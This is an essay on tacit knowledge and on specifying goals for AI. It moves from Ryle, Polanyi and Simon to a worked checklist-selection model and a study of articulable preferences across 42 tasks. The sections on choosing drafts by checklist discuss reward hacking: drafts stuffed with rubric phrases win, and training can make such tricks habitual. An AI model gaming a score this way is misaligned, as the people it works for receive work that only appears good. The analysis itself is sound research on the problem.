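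A harder objection is that cyclists and violinists usually can't say what truth they know. Snowdon admits he has no completely satisfactory answer. His partial answer is that people who know a truth cannot always put it fully into words, and he calls the contrary assumption "the Myth of the Proposition". Sometimes they need a sample or a gesture. An angler holds out his hands and says the fish was *this* long. A pianist plays a chord and says *this* was how Schnabel played it. Similarly, a cyclist may know that *this*, the sequence of movements she is making, is a way to ride a bicycle.

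Snowdon was discussing ways of doing things, but the same reply could be made about standards of success. Perhaps the editor knows a truth that can only be expressed with an example, such as "a good paragraph is like *this*".

This would be of some use to someone who has to specify the goal. It means that the editor may have something definite in mind even if they can't describe it, and that their claim is true or false, so a colleague can dispute it. The example is also easy to pass on. Snowdon observes that each person needs their own sample to know a taste, like that of strawberries, whereas any number of people can read the same paragraph.

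But it would not give the specifier any conditions. The gap in pointing that Polanyi described remains, since "like this" leaves open which features matter. Standards also raise a problem that chords do not, because they have to cover paragraphs that nobody has written yet. A student who knows that this is how Schnabel played the chord can succeed by playing it the same way, but nobody writes a second good paragraph by copying out the first. The example helps with new paragraphs only if the person who receives it can already tell which ones are like it in the right way, so the specifier still needs a competent judge.

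Followers of Ryle make a similar complaint about the intellectualist account of skill. Julia Tanney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, argues that people can grasp a proposition properly or improperly, and under the right or wrong mode, so the regress starts again. If intellectualists answer that the grasping just happens through some mental mechanism, she asks why we need the proposition if it no longer explains what they introduced it to explain. She also distrusts arguments from grammar. Her puppy, Rasteau, has learned to sit on command. We can say that he knows how to sit when told or that he knows that he should, and in this context we mean the same thing, though nobody supposes that he has grasped a proposition.

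Noë's *Against intellectualism* (2005) went further and argued that Stanley and Williamson give no reason to take their proposal seriously. Some of the disagreement may come from a change of subject. Kremer's *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* returns to the doctrine that Ryle set out to attack, which holds that practical activities count as intelligent only because people consider propositions in their minds while doing them. Snowdon rejects this doctrine too.

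This dispute matters less to the editor than one might expect, because neither view provides a list of conditions for a good paragraph or rules one out. Intellectualists hold that the editor knows a truth about good paragraphs that can be expressed only with an example, while Ryle's followers hold that the editor has an ability to judge paragraphs and shows it by judging them.

### Four combinations

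Ryle tends to treat rules and criteria together, which makes it easy to miss that someone can write out how to do the work without stating the standard for it, or the reverse. The table below is based on what people have put into words, which may be less than they could.

| | Standard stated | Standard not stated |
|---|---|---|
| Execution stated | Getting from London to Swansea by train before midday | Cooking a dish from one of Mrs Beeton's recipes |
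| Execution not stated | Hitting a bull's eye | Making a good joke |

In one of Snowdon's examples, a traveller takes the 7.30 from Paddington to Reading and then the right connections to Swansea, where anyone with a watch can tell whether the plan worked. Mrs Beeton's reader also has printed steps to follow, but the diners can only say that they want the food to be "palatable" and recognise it when they taste it.

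Ryle's marksman can advise his neighbour about wind and refraction, so he can state some of the execution, though probably not all of it. A single shot succeeds if it hits the mark on the target, but Ryle pointed out that one bull's eye may be a fluke, so it doesn't show that someone is a good shot. To decide whether a soldier can shoot, we look at his later shots, his past record, the excuses he makes and the advice he gives, and no single one of these settles it. A standard may therefore be easy to state for a piece of work and much harder to state for the ability behind it.

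A wit can state neither a recipe for making jokes nor a test for judging them. But where a job belongs in the table can depend on who is doing it. Ryle imagined a well-trained sailor boy who can tie complex knots and see whether someone else is tying them correctly, but who probably can't describe how to do it. For the boy, tying a knot belongs with making a joke. For someone with a good manual of knots, it belongs with the train journey, because the manual gives the steps and a drawing of the finished knot. Even someone who has never been to sea can use it to check the boy's work. No manual of jokes yet gives that much help to a reader without a sense of humour.

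## Why would an unstatable goal hinder specification more than capability?

Someone who has never been to sea could use the manual of knots to make a knot as well as to check the sailor boy's. With a rope and enough patience, they could tangle it one way after another until the result matched the drawing, without having known how to tie the knot. So a test for finished work can sometimes replace the skill of producing it, provided there can be enough attempts. Machine learning relies on this substitution, and philosophers were already arguing about a version of it in the 1970s, starting from a puzzle in Plato.

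### Searching for what you do not know

In Plato's *Meno*, the young aristocrat Meno asks Socrates whether virtue can be taught. Socrates answers that he does not know what virtue is and invites Meno to define it, then finds fault with each of his attempts. Meno asks how anyone can look for something without knowing what it is, and how they would know they had found it. Terence Irwin, cited in *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014), describes the trouble as an inability to distinguish the object of the inquiry from other things.

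Polanyi thought this puzzle showed that we can know important things we cannot tell. In a passage of *The Tacit Dimension* reproduced in *more Meno*, he presents it as a dilemma in which people who know what they are looking for have no problem to solve, and people who don't know have no hope of finding it. Yet people have been solving hard problems for more than two thousand years. Polanyi's explanation was that a scientist who sees a good problem has an inkling of how some puzzling facts fit together but cannot yet say how.

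Michael Bradie objected in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) that the paradox as Polanyi put it can be "easily subverted" without appealing to tacit knowing. In *Hope and Understanding* (2000), Gibbions agrees with most commentators that the paradox is easy to resolve, though he thinks some related problems are harder.

In 1976, Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, offered an answer to Polanyi's dilemma. He argued that a searcher needs a test for candidates but not a method for finding them. The dilemma assumes that if you know what you are looking for, you must already have it. Someone who has only the test knows what they are looking for but still has to find it.

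Guarini (2003), reviewing Lorenzo Magnani's *Abduction, Reason, and Science*, reports that Magnani makes this point with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. To refute it, someone has to find an even number above 2 that is not. They can test a candidate by subtracting each smaller prime and checking whether the remainder is prime. The number 28 is not a counterexample, because 28 − 5 = 23, which is prime. They can test one number after another without knowing where a counterexample might be or whether one exists. Computer scientists call this method generate and test.

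In the *Meno*, Socrates asks a slave boy for a square with twice the area of one whose sides are two feet long. The boy suggests sides of four feet, which give an area of sixteen square feet instead of eight, and then sides of three feet, which give nine. He can see that both guesses are wrong well before he sees that the side he needs is the diagonal of the original square.

Guarini points out that this reply does not yet explain how to generate hypotheses. A searcher can generate even numbers by counting upwards, but a scientist cannot count through all possible theories. Simon (1987) argued in *The Scientist as Problem Solver* that finding problems is not mysterious either. Scientists notice them when something contradicts what they expected, and KEKADA, a program he worked on with Deepak Kulkarni, responds to failed expectations by looking for explanations. This may account for some of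 Polanyi's inklings, but it does not explain how a scientist tells which surprises are worth pursuing.

Simon's reply defeats the dilemma that Polanyi stated, but it depends heavily on the test. Virtue has no test like measuring a square. Even so, as Gibbions notes, the dialogue assumes that Meno can pick out examples of virtue and that Socrates will agree with him. Meno cannot say what the examples have in common. When he proposes that virtue is the ability to rule over people, Socrates asks whether that could be the virtue of a child or a slave, and the definition fails. The two men are searching by generate and test, using their own recognition of cases as the test. A search can therefore proceed without a written test as long as somebody who recognises success can judge each candidate.

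### When nobody can write the test

*The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (Simon, 1973) lists the conditions proposed for calling a problem well structured. The first is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, together with a mechanical way to apply it. Most of the others concern whether the problem solver can represent every situation, move and relevant piece of knowledge with a practical amount of computing. An ill-structured problem fails to meet at least one of these conditions.

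Proving a theorem in formal logic meets the first condition if a mechanical proof checker is available. In 1973, programs usually failed on difficult theorems because there was too much to search, an obstacle that AI systems overcame for several famous problems in 2026. Chess meets the condition only in principle. The best move is well defined, but no program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so it picks the move that scores highest on an approximate evaluation function. Simon observed that a program could find that move and still be far from finding the winning one. The function is a proxy for winning, and anyone can test how good a proxy it is by counting the program's wins.

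Designing a house is further from the ideal, because the architect starts with no definite criterion. The client mentions the size of the family, the number of rooms and a budget, which Simon says the architect will multiply by 1.5 or 2 before accepting. The architect discovers further requirements during the work. When planning the heating, for example, the architect remembers or looks up in a handbook that the house should stay at 70 degrees Fahrenheit and that the temperature outside may fall to −5. Each small job becomes well structured once its requirements are known, though the design as a whole never does. Simon concluded from this that AI would need no new kinds of mechanism to handle ill-structured problems.

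This convincingly describes how work gets started without a complete criterion, but in Simon's account the criterion still has to come from the architect's memory, reference books, specialists and conversations with the client. An architect who had never learned that people want warm houses would have no reason to check the heating. Simon allowed that some appropriate criteria may never come to mind, and that a finished design may pass every test the architect still remembers while breaking a requirement it met earlier. Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, and Simon remarked that this did not greatly disturb him, though Wright's clients might have judged the houses by different criteria.

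A complete list of requirements would also not specify how to trade them off. Simon quotes an account from the 1920s of how the British navy designed a battleship. Some fourteen departments had a say in the details, and their requirements for guns, engines, armour and other equipment usually conflicted. Officials then met to find the compromises that "will least impair the value of the ship", and no department's list could specify how much armour was worth giving up for more speed.

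Simon had met this difficulty as a student in 1935, when he studied how Milwaukee divided its playground budget between maintenance and activity leaders. According to economic theory, the next dollar should bring the same return wherever the city spent it. Nobody was deciding this way, and Simon could not see how they would compare a better-kept playground with better leadership. Officials wanted more money for whichever part they were responsible for. He concluded that people in organisations make such decisions manageable by adopting partial goals that are easier to act on. Choosing weights for a rubric poses the same problem. It may be fairly easy to score a paragraph for accuracy and for brevity, yet very hard to say how many points of one should make up for a point of the other.

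Rittel and Webber (1973) took a much gloomier view of social policy in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, published the same year as Simon's paper. They called policy problems "wicked" and said that nobody can describe them definitively. A society with many competing values, they argued, has no undisputed public good and no objective definition of equity. If they are right, even a policy planner with a perfect memory would lack the criterion, because there is no agreed one to remember. Simon's optimism is better suited to designing houses, because the owners can at least live in the result and say whether they like it.

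### What the success signal has to supply

Early AI programs needed people to supply both the test and much of the method. Simon's General Problem Solver required a description of the solution or a test for it, along with the permitted operations and a table showing which operations reduced which differences from the goal. The chess program he built with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw in the 1950s had separate move generators for aims such as controlling the centre and keeping the king safe. Expert systems, which imitated specialists by following hand-written rules, worked similarly. Guarini describes the medical program NEOANEMIA, which selects plausible diagnoses, ranks them, deduces what else should be true of the patient under each, and asks for new information to compare with those deductions. A doctor who could not explain how to choose plausible diagnoses could have contributed little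 to such a program.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati writes in "Polanyi's Revenge", a column in *Communications of the ACM*, that AI systems could play chess and reason like specialists long before they could recognise a face, almost the reverse of the order in which babies develop. Perception improved only after the internet made labelled data plentiful, such as photographs marked as showing a cat. The people who label the photographs only have to recognise cats, and the system has to work out how to reach the same verdicts.

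Kambhampati complains that AI researchers then began to learn everything from data, including things that people can state perfectly well. He cites a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, even though the puzzle's rules are simple. He compares this to joining a company, refusing to read its standard procedures and working them out by observation instead. One drawback is that people cannot easily inspect a procedure the system has worked out for itself. Kambhampati mentions that surgical markings next to harmless moles could mislead a commercial melanoma detector.

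The standard was not the problem in that case, since a mole either is a melanoma or isn't. But the example shows why the standard matters more with learned methods. Programmers can check steps they wrote themselves. When the steps are hidden in a trained network, developers have to judge the network mostly by its results, so they need to know which results are good.

Games show how far a system can get when the signal is sound. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or hand-written strategic advice, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Grandmasters know a lot about chess that they have never managed to put into words. AlphaZero didn't need that knowledge from them, but it did need the rules, which define checkmate and so determined the result of every game it played.

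The argument that a tacit goal is more of an obstacle than tacit execution can be set out in steps:

1. Search and training find ways of acting that earn a high success signal.
2. They can do this even if nobody can describe those ways of acting.
3. The signal comes from outside the search, for example from the rules of a game or from somebody's judgment.
4. If the signal leaves out part of the goal, nothing steers the search towards that part.
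5. So learning from a signal removes the need to state the execution, but somebody still has to convey the goal.

Under step 4, the result may still have good qualities that the signal leaves out, because good qualities often go together. A program that rewards paragraphs under 120 words will probably find some that are clearer too, because cutting tends to remove clutter. How much this helps depends on how closely the signal tracks the goal and how hard the system searches.

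### Choosing a draft by its checklist score

Suppose that an editor can recognise a good draft but has no time to read them all, so a developer ranks them with a checklist. Let the quality of the drafts, as the editor would judge it, follow a standard normal distribution, which is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A draft of quality 0 is average and a draft of quality 2 is better than about 98 per cent of them. Let the checklist scores follow the same curve, with a correlation of 0.7 between score and quality. Quality *Q* is then related to the score *S* by

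Q = 0.7 S + 0.71 E

where *E* is everything the editor cares about that the checklist misses. It varies as much as the score does and has nothing to do with it. (The factor 0.71 is √(1 − 0.7²), which keeps the standard deviation of quality at 1.)

The developer picks the draft with the highest score. Since this choice ignores *E*, the chosen draft's *E* is 0 on average, and its expected quality is 0.7 times its score. If the highest of *n* scores is expected to be *m*, picking by checklist gives an expected quality of 0.7*m*, while a perfect judge, who picks the draft of highest quality, gets *m* on average.

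| Number of drafts | Quality of the checklist's choice | Quality of a perfect judge's choice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.08 | 1.54 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 1.76 | 2.51 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 2.27 | 3.24 | 0.97 |

The checklist's choice gets better as the number of drafts grows. With 1,000 drafts, its choice is very good by the editor's own standard, even though nobody has stated that standard. In this sense, a tacit goal does not stop a system from becoming more capable. But the shortfall doubles between 10 drafts and 1,000, and the scores don't show it. The winner among 1,000 drafts scores 3.24 on average, so a developer who looks only at scores would overestimate its quality by almost one standard deviation.

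More searching can make up for a mediocre checklist, but the number of drafts needed rises steeply. A system using the checklist needs about 44 drafts to match a perfect judge choosing from 10, and more than 300,000 to match one choosing from 1,000. A better checklist also helps more when the system can search more. Raising the correlation from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.15 to the quality of the draft chosen from 10 and 0.32 to the quality of the draft chosen from 1,000.

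These figures assume that expected quality rises in proportion to the score, however high the score gets. This assumption can fail if the checklist rewards something that is good only up to a point. If it gives a point for every supporting example, the third example may improve a draft but the thirtieth may ruin it, so the top-scoring drafts could be worse than those just below them.

Selecting drafts by checklist can also fail because a few drafts score highly for bad reasons. Suppose one draft in a thousand consists largely of phrases lifted from the checklist, and such a draft scores 6 but has a quality of −1. Among 10 drafts, the chance of finding one is only 1 per cent, and the expected quality of the selected draft is 1.06, almost the same as before. With 100 drafts it rises to 1.49. With 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one such draft appears and is selected, and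 the expected quality falls to 0.20. With 10,000, this is almost certain, and the developer would do better to pick a draft at random.

Training a system on a score can be riskier than using the score to choose among its drafts, because training changes which drafts it writes. Ranking drafts doesn't make a trick that earns high scores any more common. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more common, so a trick that began as a one-in-a-thousand accident can become the system's usual way of writing.

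### Does a worker need the standard too?

A worker needs to know what good work is, just as a judge does. Ryle counted noticing and correcting one's own lapses as part of skill. An editor, for example, moves a sentence, rereads the paragraph, decides that it is worse and moves the sentence back. Someone who could not tell whether a change had helped would not know which changes to keep. If a machine lacks the standard because nobody could give it one, we should expect it to be a worse writer as well as a badly instructed one, so the tacit goal would limit capability too.

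The objection is stronger for longer work. Suppose a document has twenty paragraphs, with ten versions of each, and that a good document is just a series of good paragraphs. A writer who can judge individual paragraphs can find the best document by reading 200 paragraph versions, while one who can judge only whole documents may have to compare as many as 10²⁰ combinations, which is infeasible. Simon's chess program has a similar problem. Checkmate is clearly defined, but a program that cannot search to the end of the game also needs a way to judge which positions are promising, and it plays badly if it judges them poorly.

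AlphaZero learned to estimate who was likely to win from a given chess position by training on the results of its own games. When the final result is a reliable measure of success, a system can develop its own standards for the intermediate steps, even if no one can state them. An essay has no final result like checkmate, so a model that writes essays would have to learn what makes one good in some other way.

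A language model's standard for good writing most likely comes from human text. Before any training on rewards, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of this text, including polished prose, clumsy prose, reviews, teachers' comments and arguments about which of two versions is better. It would be hard to predict what a reviewer will say about a story without learning something about what reviewers admire. The model can acquire a standard without anyone having stated it, somewhat as Polanyi's apprentice learns from a master, and then use that standard to revise its own work.

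This is a good answer to the claim that an unstated goal must keep a machine from doing good work. It also weakens the argument about specification more than one might expect. If the model already shares the editor's standard, the editor may only need to name the goal, as in "make this paragraph better," without stating what would make it better, just as with a trusted colleague.

It is hard to know whether the model shares the editor's standard. Human text contains many standards. The same novel gets admiring and contemptuous reviews, and a model that predicts text well has to be able to produce both. The word "better" might lead it to apply the editor's standard or a marketing department's, and only someone who can recognise what the editor wants can tell which it applied. Text also records much more about what people think of stories than about what a tea taster notices in a good cup.

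A model that has picked up a standard will not necessarily act on it. Suppose a model can tell a lively paragraph from a dull one, and would say which is which if asked. If developers then train it with the editor's three-item rubric, on which a dull paragraph can earn full marks, the training gives it no reason to prefer the lively one. If dull paragraphs meet the three criteria more reliably, the model will learn to write dull ones, and a more capable model would learn this faster.

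## How much of what people value in finished work can be written down?

The harm a rubric like this does depends on how much of the editor's standard it leaves out. The editor cannot tell us how much that is, because they have already written down everything they could. But an investigator can collect many of the editor's choices and look for a written rule that reproduces them.

In *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, the psychologist Hoffman (1960) set aside what a clinician experiences while thinking and looked for a formula that would predict the clinician's judgments. The simplest candidate is a weighted sum of the information about the patient, such as test scores. It works like the sum in a rubric, except that nobody has to state the weights, because the investigator calculates the ones that best fit the clinician's past judgments. Hoffman also described formulas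 that multiply pairs of scores, for clinicians who read one score differently depending on another.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested how well a weighted sum could reproduce the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from most neurotic to most psychotic, using only the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. Psychologists generally believed that telling neurotic from psychotic patients depended on the overall pattern of the scores, so a weighted sum should work badly. Yet for the typical psychologist, the sum correlated at about 0.77 with the psychologist's own ratings. The psychologist's ratings correlated at 0.28 with the patients' actual diagnoses and the formula's at 0.31, although Goldberg had fitted the formula without using the diagnoses.

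A formula that copies a psychologist's judgments can beat the psychologist because it is never bored, ill or distracted. By Goldberg's equations, consistency raised the formula's accuracy by about 0.07, while ignoring patterns in the scores lowered it by about 0.05. So the psychologists did see something real in the patterns, but their lapses cancelled out the benefit. When he averaged the ratings of all 29, which removes most individual lapses, the average did slightly better than the formula fitted to it (0.35 against 0.33). *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), a reanalysis of the same data, found that formulas that included the scatter of a patient's scores matched the psychologists' judgments better than the plain sum.

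The psychologists could not have written down these weights, and many would have denied that a simple weighted sum could come close to their judgments. An observer still wrote down most of the rule, which is a good reason not to assume that a rule can't be stated just because the people who use it haven't stated it. The same may hold for judgments of quality. According to *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*, formulas beat trained people's intuition in the studies that Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, at predicting outcomes such as the ratings professors gave to new PhDs.

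But the psychologists were given each patient's data as 11 numbers, while a short story doesn't come with a score for suspense. Before anyone can weigh suspense against style, a reader has to judge how much of each the story has, and most of the unstated knowledge may be in that judgment.

### Three ways to predict a preference

Spangher and colleagues studied this harder problem using language models as the readers. They collected 2.8 million texts that people had already judged in the course of work or leisure, and set 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: mathematics, software, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. They counted 317 million judgments in all. About 16 million are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from totals such as likes and follows.

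The researchers inferred people's preferences from past decisions instead of asking anyone to compare texts for the study. They looked at whether the maintainers of a software project had accepted a code change, whether a conference had accepted a paper, or whether readers had upvoted a story. Then they built three predictors to tell the preferred texts from the others.

One predictor uses only programs. For a code change, a program can count how many failing tests the change fixes. For a story, it can measure paragraph lengths or estimate from the verbs whether the action rises.

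Another uses both programs and written criteria, with a language model as the judge. The criteria include "every inference warranted, no jumps" for mathematical answers and "no stumbles read aloud; rhythm holds" for stories.

The remaining predictor, the full model, learns directly from texts and how they fared, without being told what to look for. Spangher and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, on this task with and without the criterion scores added to the text, and kept whichever version did better.

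Automatic methods compared preferred texts with others and proposed criteria that might separate them. The search also drew on 53,413 criteria from published rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. The researchers then trained a model to combine the scores, so the weights came from the outcomes, as Goldberg's came from the ratings. A working editor has none of these aids, so the study comes much closer to testing whether an investigator could write the standard down than whether the people who hold it could. It also counts the weights as part of the written criteria, although nobody wrote them.

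### Story upvotes

The accuracy measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen preferred text a higher score than a randomly chosen non-preferred one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1.

One of the tasks uses stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. The programs reached 0.609, the programs and written criteria together 0.665, and the full model 0.792. Since guessing already earns 0.5, the share of the predictable preference that the written criteria capture is

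(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.165 / 0.292 ≈ 57%

The *articulability gap* is the difference between the full model and the written criteria, here 0.127, or 43 per cent of the preference the full model can predict. The *verifiability gap* is the difference between the written criteria and the programs alone, here 0.056. The full model still gets about one pair in five the wrong way round. With more training stories it reached 0.802, which would lower the share captured by the written criteria to about 55 per cent.

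The full model might also be using cues that have nothing to do with quality. Spangher and colleagues identified 70 such cues for stories, including the number of blank lines and short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. After they removed the influence of all 70, the full model's AUC fell to 0.737. If the AUC of the written criteria stays at 0.665, the stated share rises to 0.165/0.237, or about 70 per cent. The unstated share is 34 per cent if it is instead calculated from how much the full model adds to the criteria and the cues combined.

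Timing is another problem. A predictor given only the times and order in which people posted the stories reaches 0.829, higher than the full model's score from the text. Comparing only stories posted at similar points in the queue shrinks the gap by about 30 per cent. The written criteria probably capture more than half of the predictable preference in this task, but it is hard to be much more precise.

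It is also unclear which cues to remove. If readers enjoy short paragraphs, for example, then paragraphing is part of what makes a story good for them. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that no statistical test can settle this. They had to decide what belonged to a standard before measuring how much of it people can state, so they had a language model judge whether each cue concerned the quality of the work, with another model to arbitrate disagreements.

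### Differences between fields

The researchers could calculate the articulability gap for 28 tasks. The table gives each predictor's AUC on some of them, along with the stated share, calculated as above.

| What people decided | Programs | With written criteria | Full model | Stated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers upvote a story | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Researchers cite a paper | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
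| A conference singles out a paper | 0.531 | 0.589 | 0.639 | 64% |
| Maintainers accept a code change | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
| Readers upvote a joke | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Readers click on a BBC article | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
| An asker accepts a programming answer | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Editors put an article on a homepage | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

The written criteria capture at least 85 per cent of predictable preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and academic research. Programs alone capture 13 to 80 per cent. Even mathematics has a gap, because the task is to predict which answer people preferred rather than which was correct. On a question-and-answer site for mathematics, automatic checks of correctness barely predicted which answer the asker would accept, with an AUC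 of 0.55 at most.

The unstated share tends to be smaller for texts that answer a question than for texts that have to stand on their own. It averages 13 per cent for answers, public comments and the like, and 30 per cent for stories, papers and jokes. It is 8 to 12 per cent for programmers' answers to questions, but 28 per cent for a code change offered to an existing project. A question supplies part of the standard for its answer, which may explain the difference. Spangher and colleagues noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

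The researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words, but the written criteria captured about 85 per cent of what was predictable in joke upvotes. They remark that jokes apparently can be explained in words. This looks like strong evidence that someone else could state the standard for jokes that Ryle's witty person could not.

One of the two strongest criteria was "misdirection/reveal", a condition that a joke can meet or fail. The other was "virality/shareability", which requires the judge to predict whether people will want to pass the joke on. That is nearly the question the criterion was supposed to help answer. A language model can make a fair guess because it has read a huge number of jokes and reactions to them. But like "the joke is funny", the virality criterion is accurate but of little use to a reader without a sense of humour. Spangher and colleagues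 accept that how much anyone can articulate depends on who is reading.

Jokes may also be easier because they are short. In the tasks that rely on popular votes, the unstated share grows with the length of the text, from jokes of about fifteen words to stories of about six hundred.

### Could better criteria close the gap?

The search may have missed some criteria. For stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668. To estimate what the search had missed, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. Suppose the last round of searching raised the AUC by *G*, and a fraction *μ* of the criteria it proposed were new. The criteria still undiscovered should then add no more than about

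G × μ / (1 − μ)

If the last round added 0.01 and 40 per cent of its proposals were new, the remaining rounds would add at most 0.01 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.007. This assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers checked the estimate by stopping old searches early at 30 points, and the later gains stayed within the bound each time. But for five tasks, including paper citations and the BBC articles, the bound is above 0.05, so more searching might narrow those gaps considerably. Also, no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an expert might have thought of criteria the search missed.

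Rewriting the instructions for each judge model helped little, improving results by at most 0.05 on conference decisions and at most 0.01 on the other two tasks. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not help.

Two people then read the texts that the full model rated correctly but the written criteria did not. The good ones were often clearly written, had a twist or did something new. Novelty is easy to put into words, but the judge model reads one text at a time and has nothing to compare it with. Asked whether a joke makes a cheap or overused move, the judge said yes for 99 per cent of jokes, though someone with an archive of old jokes could apply the same criterion well.

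In a smaller comparison on citations, predicting a paper's success only from how the most similar papers had fared scored 0.739, while the written criteria scored 0.627. Adding this prediction to the criteria closed 46 per cent of the gap, so a good part of the gap came from what the judge had not read. The same method added little or nothing for stories and jokes.

For stories, the researchers instead trained a predictor on 60-word summaries written by a language model that had no access to the votes. This predictor scored 0.771, compared with 0.802 for one trained on the complete stories, and so kept 77 per cent of the full-story predictor's advantage over the written criteria. Removing all praise and blame from the summaries made hardly any difference. Most of what readers respond to in these stories can therefore be captured in a short, plain description. But the predictor still had to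 learn from the votes which descriptions belonged to popular stories, because the summaries don't explain why readers prefer one story to another.

Naming the goal without giving any criteria sometimes worked well. Asked only whether a paper would be highly cited, the judge model scored 0.835, far above its score with the full set of written criteria. The same approach scored 0.724 for jokes and only 0.607 for stories. Spangher and colleagues first took the citation result as a sign that the missing preference could be stated, but withdrew that interpretation because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show what standard the model applied. The model may also have memorized which papers became famous.

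The most serious doubt about the gap is that cues unrelated to quality may explain it. After the researchers removed the influence of these cues in 13 tasks, the full model still predicted better than the written criteria in only three, one of which was story upvotes. The researchers consider this correction too harsh, because a longer story may also be better, so removing the effect of length removes some real quality. They conclude that the other ten tasks are uninformative. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the evidence for a gap in every field much weaker than the evidence for a gap in fiction.

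They also describe their finding cautiously, as a gap, and do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge. Their case rests on ruling out other explanations, including too few criteria, poor wording and a model that had already seen the texts.

### Choosing by the written criteria

A developer who uses a rubric to choose among drafts cares less about AUC than about how often the rubric picks the wrong draft. Spangher and colleagues measured this as *selection regret*, which is how much more often the full model's first choice, compared with the rubric's, was one that people had preferred.

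For 523 story prompts, choosing by the written criteria gave a well-liked story 67 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the full model and 54 per cent for a random pick. The regret was therefore about 6 percentage points. Regret was positive in 13 of 16 tasks, although several had only a handful of groups to choose from, and it was zero in two. The remaining task was to predict which captions readers liked in a cartoon contest. The written criteria did better there, but neither predictor was given the cartoon.

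When the researchers deleted criteria, regret rose as the gap widened, and it made little difference which criteria they deleted. This fits the earlier calculation about choosing drafts by checklist, where the loss depends on how closely the score tracks quality.

The researchers also had language models write new stories, jokes and answers, mixed these with human ones, and had both predictors rank each mixture. On average, the text that the full model ranked highest stood at the 71st percentile of the written criteria's ranking, and the text that the written criteria ranked highest stood at the 69th percentile of the full model's. (The main text gives the second figure as about 60, but the detailed results give 69.) Spangher and colleagues take the difference as a sign that choosing by stated criteria loses unstated preferences.

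This is weak evidence. The difference is about two percentile points, and it was reversed for mathematical answers. Nobody asked people which of the new texts they liked, so the study used the full model's ranking as a stand-in for human taste. That ranking may not match what people like. Among the mixtures for 150 story prompts, the full model ranked a human-written story first in 19 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the written criteria. People may prefer the machine-written stories, but the study can't show whether they do.

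One prompt about a necromancer shows how the written criteria and the full model differ. The written criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and scored full marks for escalation and payoff. The full model favoured a first-person account with a strong voice and no dialogue. The list included criteria for voice, so people had put that quality into words in this case. The scene with the master and apprentice scored zero on those criteria, but its other marks outweighed the zeros.

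### Popularity and agreement

Upvotes record what a particular crowd liked at the time, and citations partly record attention. An editor who wants a good paragraph may care about neither. Spangher and colleagues grouped the tasks by who made the decision, and the median gap in AUC was smallest, at 0.022, where an expert or jury picked a few winners from a pool. It was 0.044 where a gatekeeper accepted or rejected each text and 0.047 where a community voted.

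Fiction shows the contrast most clearly. The full model was no better than the written criteria at predicting which very short stories made an annual list of the best, but the criteria had an AUC of only 0.605. The taste of the person who chose the stories may include a great deal that no predictor detected.

The gap also tended to grow with the number of people behind a decision, though that number explains only about 15 per cent of the variation between tasks. The researchers connect this trend with what the sociologist Harry Collins calls *collective tacit knowledge*, which people acquire by taking part in a group whose norms change too often for anyone to write them down. Crowds also differ from juries in simpler ways. Timing and fame affect how many votes a text gets, and people in a crowd may want different things.

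When people want different things, it can look as if their standard can't be stated. In one task, predictors had to identify which posts moderators had removed from four Reddit communities for long-form writing and discussion. With a single set of weights for all four, the programs and written criteria reached an AUC of 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. When the researchers kept the same criteria but fitted the weights separately for each community, the AUC rose to between 0.696 and 0.837, depending on the community. Most of the apparent gap had come from averaging communities that cared about different things. In eight other tasks, including predicting story upvotes, separate weights for each subfield did not close the gap.

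## Do experts lack the words for a shared standard, or lack a shared standard?

Gaps measured from recorded preferences can show that a written rule leaves something out, but not why. Finding out why requires going back to the people who made the judgments.

Suppose a paragraph scores 10 on the editor's rubric and is still bad. The condition it breaks could be missing from the rubric for any of these reasons:

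- Nobody bothered to state it. The editor knows that a paragraph must not libel anyone and didn't think of it while writing the rubric.
- Editors share it but can't put it into words. They would all reject the paragraph, and none of them could explain why in a way that helped an outsider reject the next one.
- Editors don't share it. This editor rejects the paragraph and the editor at the next desk would print it.
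- It did not exist yet. The editor had no view on whether a paragraph may address the reader directly until one did.

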